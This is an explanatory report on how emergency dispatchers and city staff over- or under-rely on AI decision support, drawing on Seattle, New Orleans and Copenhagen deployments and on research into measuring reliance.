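# Overtrust and undertrust in AI decision support for emergency dispatch and city services

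## AI advice in dispatch centres and city departments

AI decision support is software that gives a recommendation, score or alert to a person, who then makes the decision. Emergency dispatch centres use it while they take calls and send out ambulances, fire engines and police. City departments use it for slower decisions, such as which report of child neglect needs an investigator or which restaurant an inspector should visit first. In both settings staff can follow the advice or set it aside, and either choice can be a mistake. A dispatcher may send a very sick caller to a telephone nurse by following a wrong recommendation, or miss a cardiac arrest by ignoring a correct one. How often each mistake happens depends on how accurate the software is, how much staff trust it, how busy they are and what they expect to happen to them if a case goes badly.

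Short staffing drives much of the interest in AI advice. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* cites a survey of 1,379 emergency communications centre workers, from dispatchers to directors, in which 74% reported open positions and 58% reported difficulty hiring. Understaffed centres have a strong reason to buy software that saves attention, but they also have less attention to spare for checking its recommendations.

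### One emergency call, from answer to ambulance

When all call-takers at 911, the US emergency number, are busy, callers wait in a queue, which is the first point where software can help. Alex Dizengof, co-founder of the software company Carbyne, says in Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI* that hundreds of people in New Orleans would call about a single rush-hour crash, and someone reporting a heart attack had to wait behind them. Software can compare the location of each new call with open incidents to identify probable duplicates. It can also separate emergencies from questions about noise or permits.

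During an emergency call, speech recognition can transcribe the conversation and machine translation can render it in another language. These outputs aren't recommendations, but the call-taker acts on them. If the software drops the "not" from "he is not breathing", she has in effect received bad advice, and she is unlikely to catch the error if the caller is speaking a language she doesn't know. Ambulance crews can make checks that a call-taker couldn't make with a frightened caller on the line. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a pilot, starting in August 2026, in which an app transcribes the crew's conversation with the patient. The crew corrects the transcript, a language model extracts the medical facts, and the crew checks those facts before pasting them into the patient's record by hand.

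The call-taker follows a protocol, a script of questions to establish what is wrong and how urgent it is. Recognising cardiac arrest matters most, because the call-taker can coach the caller through chest compressions before an ambulance arrives. Software can analyse the call as it happens and raise an alert when the words and sounds resemble those of past arrests. In Danish research, software from Corti, a Copenhagen company, recognised arrests faster than human dispatchers but raised more false alarms. A later trial in Copenhagen showed such alerts to working dispatchers.

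AI can also advise dispatchers when a caller's complaint may be minor. In a newspaper investigation, *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, Beekman (2026) reports that since December 2023 Corti's software has analysed all of the Seattle Fire Department's 911 medical calls and prompted dispatchers with a pop-up message when a call looks suitable for a nurse line in Texas. The nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment or a ride to a clinic, or order an ambulance, which may take hours. In 2022, before the prompts existed, a retiree whom dispatchers had transferred to the nurse line waited more than ten hours for an ambulance and was later found dead in her apartment.

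Calls sent to the nurse line rose by 32% (a Corti news release had put the rise at 50%). If the prompts caused the rise, they changed dispatchers' behaviour, but the figure doesn't show whether the extra callers belonged on the nurse line. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director, had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent, because some used the nurse line much more readily than others. The prompts didn't do so, a result that bears more directly on reliance. Dispatchers may have given the same prompts different weight, though differences in habit or in the calls each person happened to take could produce the same pattern. In May 2026 the department had no figures to share on outcomes for callers. Officials later told a city council committee that the University of Washington was evaluating the program, according to Beekman, in *Seattle officials question FD over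 ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*.

Accuracy may also differ from caller to caller. According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), a 2019 memo warned that AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race, and the department did not address the warning before using the software on live calls. If the warning was right, a dispatcher whose trust matches the prompts' average accuracy would still trust them too much for some callers.

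When patients outnumber ambulances, someone has to decide who waits. Software can rank the waiting patients by predicted risk, and a Swedish trial tested this approach in working dispatch centres. Dispatch software can also propose which vehicle to send, based on each unit's position, equipment and expected travel time. A more elaborate system can predict where the next calls will come from and advise holding the nearest ambulance back. The dispatcher may have information the software lacks, such as that a bridge closed ten minutes ago.

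Seattle first used Corti's AI only to review completed calls, because human reviewers could get through just a small percentage of them. Boston's ambulance service has used it for the same purpose. The software now advises Seattle's dispatchers, and its earlier use in checking their work could well affect how they respond to its prompts.

### The same pattern in city departments

A child-protection hotline works similarly, but more slowly. A teacher or neighbour reports a concern, and a screener decides whether to send an investigator. Software can compute a risk score from the family's past contact with public agencies and show it to the screener before she decides. In patrol planning, a police supervisor receives a map of where software predicts crime and chooses where to send officers. An inspection department receives a list of restaurants or buildings ranked by predicted violations.

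City department staff usually have more time than a dispatcher to question AI advice, but they often have less chance to learn whether it was right. A screener who closes a report may hear nothing more about the family, and when no inspector visits a restaurant, there is no finding to compare with the advice.

### Advising staff and answering callers

Some AI systems in 911 centres speak to callers themselves, and relying on them is quite different from relying on decision support. *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response* (Grace, Son and colleagues, 2025) separates the two using a scale from earlier research on automation. Level 1 covers tools under manual control, and Levels 2 to 4 cover decision support, which filters options and suggests choices to a human operator. Systems at Levels 5 and 6 decide and act under human control, while those at Levels 7 to 10 operate outside it. Seattle's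 prompts are decision support, because nothing happens to the call until the dispatcher transfers it.

Official documents do not always clearly separate decision support from automation. CISA's *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency, presents AI as a decision-support tool for staff. A fact sheet from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, does the same but also promotes "automating initial detection and triage". A more reliable test for decision support is whether staff see the output before it takes effect and can do something else.

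Grace and colleagues tested ChatGPT in place of a 911 call-taker, with 25 volunteers at a US university who had no first-aid training. Each was put in a room with a mannequin bleeding from the shoulder. ChatGPT's instructions varied between sessions. It told or asked about half the volunteers to reposition the body and a fifth to use a tourniquet, steps that can do harm in the wrong case. Twenty of the 25 scored 2 or lower out of 5 for their first aid. Yet they rated their trust in the AI at 18.6 on a scale that runs to 25, while the five who did well rated it at 18.0. The sessions took place in early 2024, and a current model would probably give better instructions. But people who don't know first aid would probably still have little basis for telling good instructions from bad. In decision support, a trained person stands between the software and the caller, and the dispatch centre has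 to ensure that person relies on the software to the right degree.

### Uptake in late 2026

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. The figure includes centres that are only considering a product, so the share using AI on live calls must be lower, perhaps much lower. Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human workers. NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025) had already noted increased openness to AI. NENA, an association of 911 professionals, ran that survey jointly with Carbyne, which sells such software.

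New Orleans uses AI to answer only a narrow set of 911 calls. Its 911 agency, the Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), set out the rules in *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), a rebuttal of a newspaper story. The tool, in use since autumn 2023, answers a call only when all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already reported. It asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human. A caller who says yes hears that the agency knows about the crash, and that anyone who was involved or has more to report should stay on the line. In *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, the agency's director, Fasold, rules out using the tool for other kinds of 911 call unless the agency can first ensure that it works for them.

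Government Technology reports Fasold's estimate that the tool saves at least two hours of call-taker time a day at an agency about 40% short of full staffing. More worryingly, it also reports that during the terrorist attack on Bourbon Street, the AI answered the first two 911 calls before passing them to a human, and the system listed the incident as a hit-and-run crash for roughly 20 seconds. It is unclear why the AI answered the first calls when it needs an earlier crash report to engage, and neither of the agency's statements explains this.

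Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts started instead with its ten-digit business lines. Westcomm (2026) lists licence-to-carry inquiries, noise complaints and power outages among the calls its new system, Prepared, would handle, and says each member community can define its own rules. Board minutes from the same day describe a "human-sounding bot" (Westcomm, 2026). Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) announced a phased rollout in late August. Snohomish and Kitsap counties, near Seattle, had also recently put AI agents on their non-emergency lines, and Snohomish gave its staff an AI co-pilot for emergency calls.

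Much of the visible uptake is software that talks to callers about minor or duplicate matters. A centre counted in the 42% may have no system that advises dispatchers about emergencies.

### Trust, reliance and error

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, and they often don't match. A dispatcher who doubts an alert may still act on it because she expects a supervisor to ask why she didn't. Another may think highly of the software but ignore its alert because he had already recognised the cardiac arrest. The terms below keep attitudes, actions and explanations separate. The examples are invented.

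| Term | Meaning | Example in a dispatch centre |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | How far a person expects the system's advice to be right | A dispatcher expects most cardiac-arrest alerts to be real. |
| Reliance | Whether the person acts on the advice | She starts coaching chest compressions when the alert appears. |
| Overtrust and over-reliance | Trusting the system more than its accuracy warrants, and following advice that is wrong | A dispatcher believes nurse-line prompts are almost never wrong, and transfers a caller who is having a stroke. |
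| Undertrust and under-reliance | Trusting the system less than its accuracy warrants, and rejecting advice that is right | After two false alarms a dispatcher writes off a generally accurate system, and dismisses an alert about a real arrest. |
| Override | A decision that departs from the system's recommendation | The software proposes the nearest ambulance and the dispatcher sends another. |
| Commission error | Doing something wrong because the system advised it | A dispatcher makes a patient with internal bleeding wait because the software ranked him last. |
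| Omission error | Missing a problem because the system did not flag it | No alert appears, so the dispatcher never asks whether the patient is breathing. |
| Positive predictive value | The share of alerts that turn out to be correct | If 25 of 100 cardiac-arrest alerts concern a real arrest, the value is 25%. |
| Perceived accountability | A person's expectation of having to justify a decision and bear its consequences | A dispatcher expects a disciplinary interview if she ignores an alert and the patient dies. |
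| Attribution | A person's explanation of what or who caused an outcome | A dispatcher puts a late ambulance down to a wrong address in the transcript. |
| Attribution bias | A systematic tilt in assigning causes or blame to oneself, another person, a machine or circumstances | A dispatcher blames the software for every bad transfer and credits himself with every good one. |
| Abandonment | A system falling out of use, by official withdrawal or because staff stop acting on it | The prompts still appear on every shift and nobody acts on them. |

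An override is not necessarily an error, and a commission error does not prove overtrust. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and the dispatcher cannot tell which five are wrong, following it may be her best policy, even though it will sometimes lead her to make a mistake. Seattle's assistant fire chief, Chris Lombard, said that dispatchers who ignore the prompts face no penalty. That is a statement of policy, but dispatchers act on perceived accountability, which is what they believe will happen to them.

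Research on overtrust and undertrust developed separately. Work on overtrust grew out of aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described "automation bias", the habit of following a computer's cue instead of looking for oneself. In one of their laboratory tasks, volunteers with a mostly reliable aid missed events that volunteers without one caught. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, traces both commission and omission errors to this habit. It also cites earlier reviews which found that higher accuracy raises users' trust, and that users who think a system is highly reliable often stop checking it. Work on undertrust came from forecasting, where psychologists had known since the 1950s that simple statistical formulas often match or beat expert judgement and that experts tend to resist them.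 In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this resistance "algorithm aversion". In their experiments, volunteers who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Romeo and Conti treat automation bias and algorithm aversion as opposite forms of miscalibrated trust, and say that researchers still cannot fully explain why both are so common. Both can occur in one dispatch centre on the same shift, and the centre's overall rate of accepted prompts might still look normal.

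## Measuring whether staff rely on the advice too much or too little

Any centre can use the software's log to find out how often its staff accept the advice, but not whether they accept it too often. Suppose software recommends either an ambulance or a nurse line in 1,000 calls, and dispatchers' decisions match the recommendation in 900. If they would have made the same choice unaided in 800 of those 900, the 90% agreement rate mostly reflects dispatchers and software reaching the same answer separately. Reliance can only show up in the remaining 200 of the 1,000 calls, and the agreement rate doesn't show whether the dispatcher or the software was right in those.

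Researchers use weak measures too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight reported how often they switched to its answer, but neither measure accounts for whether the advice was correct. Twenty of the experiments recruited lay people or crowd workers, so most of what follows about measurement comes from volunteers rather than people doing their own jobs.

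*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested the trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most, 12 statements written for older kinds of automation and meant to yield a single trust score. Answers from 1,485 online participants, who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI at work, fitted two scores, one for trust and one for distrust, rather than a single score. A dispatcher could expect the software to be right most of the time and still be wary of it, and averaging her answers would hide her wariness.

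Even a sound questionnaire measures attitudes rather than behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which the correlation between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed it was 0.425, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A general propensity to trust seems to be no better a guide. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which it did not predict reliance.

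### Low trust and heavy reliance in the same students

A NASA-funded experiment from 1998 shows how far people's behaviour can differ from their attitudes. In *Automation*, Skitka had 80 undergraduates track a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for events that needed a button press. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. They knew that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong directions for another six.

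Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although checking the gauges or map would have exposed each mistake.

Yet these students estimated, on average, that the aid's directions were about 82% accurate, when the true figure was 94%. They undertrusted the aid and over-relied on it at the same time. A manager who saw only these estimates would have concluded that the students needed persuading to use it more.

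Trust did matter within the group. Students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid was wrong made fewer omission errors (a correlation of −0.35) and fewer commission errors (−0.44). Skitka describes the opposite relationship in her text, but the correlations in her table are with students' estimates of the aid's failures, so the text appears to be a mistake. Commission errors correlated more strongly (0.66) with the belief that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task.

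Students who had the aid still did better overall, handling 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.68 for those without it. Skitka's averages imply that they handled about eleven more events correctly where the aid was right, but about two fewer where it was silent and four fewer where it was wrong. The students were doing a simulated cockpit task, so the numbers will probably differ on a dispatch floor. But a centre that looks only at overall performance could easily miss errors of this kind, because the gains outweigh them.

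### Finding out what staff would have decided alone

A centre needs to know what a dispatcher would have decided without the advice to tell whether she relied on it or merely agreed with it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes recording a decision before the advice appears and letting the person revise it afterwards. It excludes cases in which the first decision matches the advice, because they don't show whether the person relied on the software or on her own judgement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about these cases. If the decision has only two options, either the first decision or the advice must be right in each remaining case, so the centre can sort the cases by which was right and whether the person switched.

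Ambulance and hospital records later show that the AI was right in 120 of the 200 disagreements at the invented centre above, and the staff in the other 80. Staff switched to the AI's answer in half the cases in each group.

| | Staff switched to the AI's answer | Staff kept their own answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 60 correct decisions | 60 under-reliance errors | 120 |
| Staff were right | 40 over-reliance errors | 40 correct decisions | 80 |
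| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The staff rely on the advice both too much and too little. They finish with 100 right answers, compared with 80 if they had ignored the software and 120 if they had always followed it. A campaign to raise their trust would probably reduce the 60 under-reliance errors but add to the 40 over-reliance errors, and a warning about automation bias would do the reverse. More seriously, they switch to the AI's answer just as often when it is wrong as when it is right, so they show no sign of telling good advice from bad.

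Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online volunteers to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI. Volunteers who saw only the advice switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right, and in about 28% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues took the low second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the volunteers rejected right advice almost as often, which looks more like a general reluctance to change one's mind. Other volunteers, who also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI, switched to right advice more often (38.9%) and to wrong advice about as often (30.6%). Their average trust score was 4.40 out of 7, against 4.45 for the volunteers without highlighting, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference.

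Asking staff for a provisional decision suits slower work, such as screening reports of child neglect. A call-taker helping a caller whose child is choking can't stop to enter one. Timestamps are a rough substitute. If the call-taker had already coded a call as a cardiac arrest when the alert appeared, she didn't get the idea from the alert.

Asking staff for a provisional decision before they see the AI's advice can change how much they rely on it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed an experiment in which online participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants who had to make their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the ideal rate of reliance than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start. If a centre asks for provisional decisions during a trial and then drops the step,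 staff reliance may be further from the ideal rate in daily use than it was in the trial.

This method would also miss the omission errors in Skitka's experiment. If an aid makes a dispatcher listen less closely, her provisional decision is already worse before she sees the advice. When neither she nor the software detects a cardiac arrest, the case counts as agreement and drops out of the analysis. Finding such errors requires a control group that works without the advice while the software records its recommendations without showing them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) gives statistical methods for experiments that provide recommendations in some cases and withhold them in others. A human makes every decision, so the design can be used where the law requires a human decision-maker, and the results still give bounds on how well the AI would have done alone.

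A dispatch centre would probably do better to assign whole shifts rather than single calls to the control group. Dispatchers need to know that the advice is off, because otherwise they may take the absence of an alert as reassurance. This comparison shows how the software affects the group's decisions, but not which dispatchers changed their minds.

Both methods require someone to establish whether the staff member or the software was right. A centre that investigates only calls that led to complaints will see its worst errors but almost none of the bad advice that staff sensibly ignored. The centre needs outcomes for all disagreements between staff and the software, or a random sample of them, and for a sample of calls in which the software raised no alert.

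### Acting on an alert that is probably false

The table of disagreements treats all errors as equally serious, which is plainly wrong for a cardiac arrest. Let p be the probability that an alert is correct, B the benefit of responding when it is, and C the cost of responding to a false alarm, with both measured against not responding. Responding gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile on average when

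p × B > (1 − p) × C

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (B + C) > C, and therefore

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose, for illustration, that coaching chest compressions in a real arrest does 19 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. Coaching is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real arrest is above 1/20, or 5%. A dispatcher who dismisses alerts because three in four are false would be right about most of them, but could still be relying on the software too little, because a 25% chance of arrest is well above that threshold. A medical director would have to choose the real ratio, and it would vary with circumstances. When only one ambulance is free, for example, a false alarm does more harm because another patient may have to wait for that ambulance.

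In this rule, p has to be the probability that the alert is correct given everything the dispatcher already knows. The positive predictive value is the wrong number to use because it averages over all alerts, including those for arrests the dispatcher has already recognised from listening to the caller. Suppose 25 of 100 alerts concern a real arrest, so the positive predictive value is 25%. If dispatchers had already recognised 20 of those arrests when the alert appeared, 80 alerts could still change a decision. Five of them are real, or 6.25%, which is just above the threshold. If dispatchers had already recognised 22, only three of the remaining 78 alerts would be real, or 3.8%, and a dispatcher with no other reason for suspicion should not act.

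The value of p depends heavily on how common the emergency is among similar calls. Von Felten and colleagues illustrate this with breast screening. A mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of women without cancer. If 1% of those screened have cancer, then out of 1,000 women, eight with cancer and 99 without it test positive, so a positive result is right about 7% of the time. Even physicians often wrongly answer 80%. If 20% had cancer, a positive result would be right about 67% of the time.

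When a caller describes a sudden collapse and strange gasping, the patient is in a high-risk group, so an alert on that call deserves more weight. This holds only if the alert adds information the dispatcher doesn't already have. If the software raised the alert because of the gasping, and the dispatcher heard the gasping too, she shouldn't count it twice.

General test results have the same weakness. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022) note in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* that a person can't tell from 99% accuracy in testing whether the case in front of her is the one in a hundred that the software gets wrong, or whether it resembles the test cases at all. The software's record on similar cases would help her more.

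### What the published measures leave out

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for most of the common measures, including relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, the two proposed by Schemmer and colleagues. The table applies them to the invented centre.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 900/1,000 = 90% | Whether people relied on the advice, and who was right |
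| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 100/200 = 50% | Who was right |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | Correct final decisions ÷ initial disagreements | 100/200 = 50% | Whether the errors came from over-reliance or under-reliance |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice ÷ disagreements in which the AI was right | 60/120 = 50% | Over-reliance, the cost of errors, and cases where both were wrong |
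| Relative self-reliance | Rejections of wrong advice ÷ disagreements in which staff were right | 40/80 = 50% | Under-reliance, the cost of errors, and cases where both were wrong |

For numerical judgements, such as a risk score, researchers often calculate the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the AI's number. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that this measure describes how people rely on advice, but not whether they should.

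Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed took what they call the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final decision. This view counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, including mistakes that people would have made anyway. Another approach, "technology dominance", also considers the person's initial decision. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains that this approach uses odds ratios to express how strongly the AI sways people towards right or wrong answers. The approach keeps the cases in which person and AI initially agree, but its vocabulary is confusing, since someone who starts out wrong and rightly accepts good advice is said to show "beneficial over-reliance".

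Combining the two kinds of error into one score also loses information. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But participants were no better at overriding wrong advice, which they did 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without.

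Guo and colleagues have a more basic objection to judging reliance by who turned out to be right. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, they would have done better by following it more, which suggests under-reliance. Yet researchers often find that most errors in such experiments came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests over-reliance. Guo and colleagues avoid this contradiction by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows, for each case, whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. They divide the shortfall into "reliance loss", from following the AI at the wrong overall rate, and "discrimination loss", from following it in the wrong cases.

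The invented centre shows why the division matters. Suppose nothing in a call helps staff tell good advice from bad. Their best policy is then to follow the AI every time, which gives 120 right answers. They got 100, so the whole loss of 20 comes from relying on the AI too little. The 40 over-reliance errors in the table would be unavoidable under that policy.

Now suppose the calls contain clues that separate good advice from bad perfectly, so 200 right answers are possible. An ideal decision-maker who switched 100 times, as the staff did, would switch only where the AI was right and would get 180 right. Of the 100 right answers the staff lost, 20 are reliance loss and 80 are discrimination loss. Telling staff to trust the AI more, or less, would not recover those 80.

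In an experiment with questions from a US law school admission test, the original researchers suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because online participants over-relied on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their judgement.

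The method is harder to apply in a dispatch centre because it requires an estimate of how well an ideal dispatcher could have done. No two calls are the same, but treating each past call as unique gives the ideal dispatcher the benefit of hindsight and so exaggerates the discrimination loss. Grouping similar calls gives a more cautious estimate. The method also assumes a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, but a dispatcher may choose a third option, such as sending a different ambulance. Most centres would find it more practical to report relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately, with the number of cases behind each, and to weight the errors by how serious they are.

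### Splitting the results by type of call

The advice may be much better for some calls than for others. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) tested eleven language models on transcripts of invented 911 calls. Each model chose one of five police priority levels for each call. The calls came in 15 pairs, in English and Mandarin Chinese, and the calls in each pair differed in a single detail, such as whether a person wore Islamic dress, was a man or a woman, or was described as Black. No human dispatchers took part.

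The detail changed the priority by an average of 0.015 of a level in six pairs about violence in progress, such as a stabbing, and by 0.207 in nine pairs that were more ambiguous, such as a man loitering near a monument. The priority shifted by half a level or more in 34 combinations of model, call and language, all involving ambiguous calls. The shifts went in both directions, so an average that kept the plus and minus signs would have hidden much of the bias. In English, signs that a man was Muslim raised the priority of a call about a bag abandoned in the subway by 0.385 of a level and lowered the priority of the loitering call by 0.233.

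Guey and colleagues did not judge which priority was correct, so their audit measures the consistency of the advice, not its accuracy. Still, if a demographic detail is irrelevant to the danger, two different priorities for the same incident can't both be right. Dispatchers also find ambiguous calls harder. In an analysis of 515,155 police calls that Guey and colleagues cite, dispatchers correctly classified 93% of incidents in progress and 83% of other calls. Dispatchers are therefore likely to want advice most on ambiguous calls, where demographic details sway these models most.

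Pooling results from different kinds of calls can lead a centre to the wrong conclusion. Suppose that half of the 200 disagreements came from calls in English and half from calls through machine translation. The AI was right in 90 of the 100 English calls but only 30 of the 100 translated ones, and staff switched to its answer half the time in both groups. The totals, which are the same as before, suggest that staff should follow the AI more. The separate figures suggest that staff should follow it in English calls and keep their own answers in translated ones. This would give 160 right answers, compared with 120 for always following the AI.

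Uneven accuracy may also make it harder for people to learn when to rely on a system. Von Felten and colleagues gave 46 online participants a disease checker trained on data with too many cases of dengue fever. The skewed data made it harder for them to match their reliance to the quality of the advice, whereas with balanced data their reliance improved over time.

Every split leaves fewer cases to count. With 120 disagreements in which the AI was right, a switching rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. With the 30 from translated calls, the margin is about 18. A centre should therefore choose a few call types before it looks at the results, starting with those where it has reason to doubt the software. Language is an obvious choice because, in the dispatch audit, the average shift due to gender was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while the shift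 due to race was about half as large. Some types of call will be too rare for a percentage to be reliable, and a supervisor will learn more about those by listening to the recordings.

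## What trials in dispatch centres found

Two randomised trials, one in Copenhagen and one in central Sweden, compared working dispatchers' decisions with and without AI advice. In Copenhagen, alerts for cardiac arrest made no measurable difference, and the researchers concluded that dispatchers had not complied with them. In Sweden, the advice was about who should get the next ambulance. Dispatchers followed it four times in five and probably made better choices as a result. Both trials also compared what dispatchers did with what would have happened if they had always followed the software, so both provide evidence on whether dispatchers relied on it too little.

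### Alerts for cardiac arrest in Copenhagen

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) ran the trial reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* at the centre that answers emergency calls for 1.8 million people in the Copenhagen area. About 70% of its dispatchers were nurses and the rest were paramedics. A model analysed each call and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. Once the probability passed a set threshold, a random number generator determined whether the system showed a conspicuous alert on the dispatcher's main screen or only stored the time of the alert.

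Dispatchers did not know which group a call was in. If no alert appeared, the model might have found nothing, an alert might have been withheld for the trial, or the servers might have been down, as they were for about a quarter of calls. Dispatchers could therefore infer very little from the absence of an alert, which probably made them less likely to be reassured by it.

Between September 2018 and December 2019 the model processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847, of which 5,242 entered the trial. The researchers used the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry to confirm which patients had been in arrest. They also dropped some calls, including those in which someone had started chest compressions before calling. This left 654 confirmed arrests, 318 with a visible alert and 336 with a hidden one.

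Dispatchers recognised 296 of the 318 cardiac arrests with a visible alert (93.1%) and 304 of the 336 without one (90.5%). A gap this large would not be unusual if the alerts had no effect (p = 0.15). Recognition took an average of about 1.7 minutes in both groups. Dispatchers began coaching the caller through chest compressions in 64.8% of arrests with a visible alert and 61.9% of the others. This difference was not significant either.

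Yet across all the calls it processed, the model on its own detected 85.0% of 1,110 arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. It also raised many more false alarms, with a positive predictive value of 17.8% against 55.8% for dispatchers. Those rates imply that the model missed about 170 arrests and raised some 4,400 false alarms, while dispatchers missed about 250 arrests and raised about 700 false alarms.

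Earlier tests on recorded calls had shown a similar lead. In *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, Puticiu, Pop and colleagues (2025) describe a test on 108,607 Copenhagen calls, in which the model detected 84.1% of arrests and dispatchers 72.5%. They then write that the randomised trial "further validated" AI support, and give its 93.1% and 90.5% figures without mentioning that the difference was not significant, so a city official who read only their review would take a null result for a success.

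### Did the dispatchers undertrust the model?

Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result to dispatchers not complying with the alerts. Blomberg and Christensen, who initiated the system, also co-authored *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), which says that dispatchers "rarely adequately acted" on the alerts. The paper suggests a lack of trust as a possible cause, perhaps because the system raised many false alarms and did not show dispatchers which part of the conversation had triggered an alert or how confident it was.

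These reasons are plausible, but "rarely" is hard to reconcile with the 93.1% of arrests that dispatchers recognised when they received alerts. Dispatchers who received no alerts recognised 90.5% of the arrests the model flagged, so even perfect compliance could have added only 9.5 percentage points. The arrests that the model can detect seem to be mostly the ones that dispatchers also recognise. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all arrests but more than 90% of those the model flagged, so they must have recognised a much smaller share of the rest, for which the model could not produce a useful alert.

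Blomberg and colleagues planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference in recognition, which was about the model's lead over dispatchers in the earlier recordings. In effect, they assumed that the alerts would give dispatchers the model's whole advantage. A 10-point gain was impossible because dispatchers in the control group already recognised 90.5% of arrests. The trial had about an 80% chance of detecting a gain of five or six points, but it would have needed roughly 1,700 confirmed arrests in each group to have the same chance of detecting the observed gain of 2.6 points. By the usual approximation, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so the alerts may have helped a little.

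Blomberg and colleagues reported that dispatchers would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests if they had treated every alert as a real arrest. This figure has become the main evidence of under-reliance, but only 22 of the 54 patients were in the group whose dispatchers could see the alerts. The other 32 were in the control group, where dispatchers were not shown the alerts and so could not have ignored them.

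Full compliance would also have had a cost. Of the 4,283 false alerts in the trial, 1,519 concerned calls that had not received a full cardiac-arrest response, which consists of an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician. Sending one in each case would have raised the number of emergency dispatches from 56,449 to 57,968, or by 2.7%. That is about 28 extra dispatches for each additional arrest. Put differently, among alerts that dispatchers had not already acted on, the share that were right was roughly

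54 / (54 + 1,519) = 3.4%

This is much lower than the 17.8% for all alerts, because dispatchers had already recognised most of the real arrests. The figure is approximate because the two counts are defined differently. The 54 are arrests that dispatchers failed to recognise, while the 1,519 are false alerts that did not lead to a full response, and a dispatcher can send a full response without suspecting an arrest. Both counts also combine calls where the alert was visible with calls where it was hidden.

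Even a 3.4% chance of cardiac arrest may justify a full response to these alerts. By the action threshold, it is worthwhile if finding an arrest does more than 28 times as much good as a needless dispatch does harm. Dispatchers coached chest compressions in about 70% of the arrests they recognised. At that rate, they would have coached callers for about 37 of the 54 extra patients.

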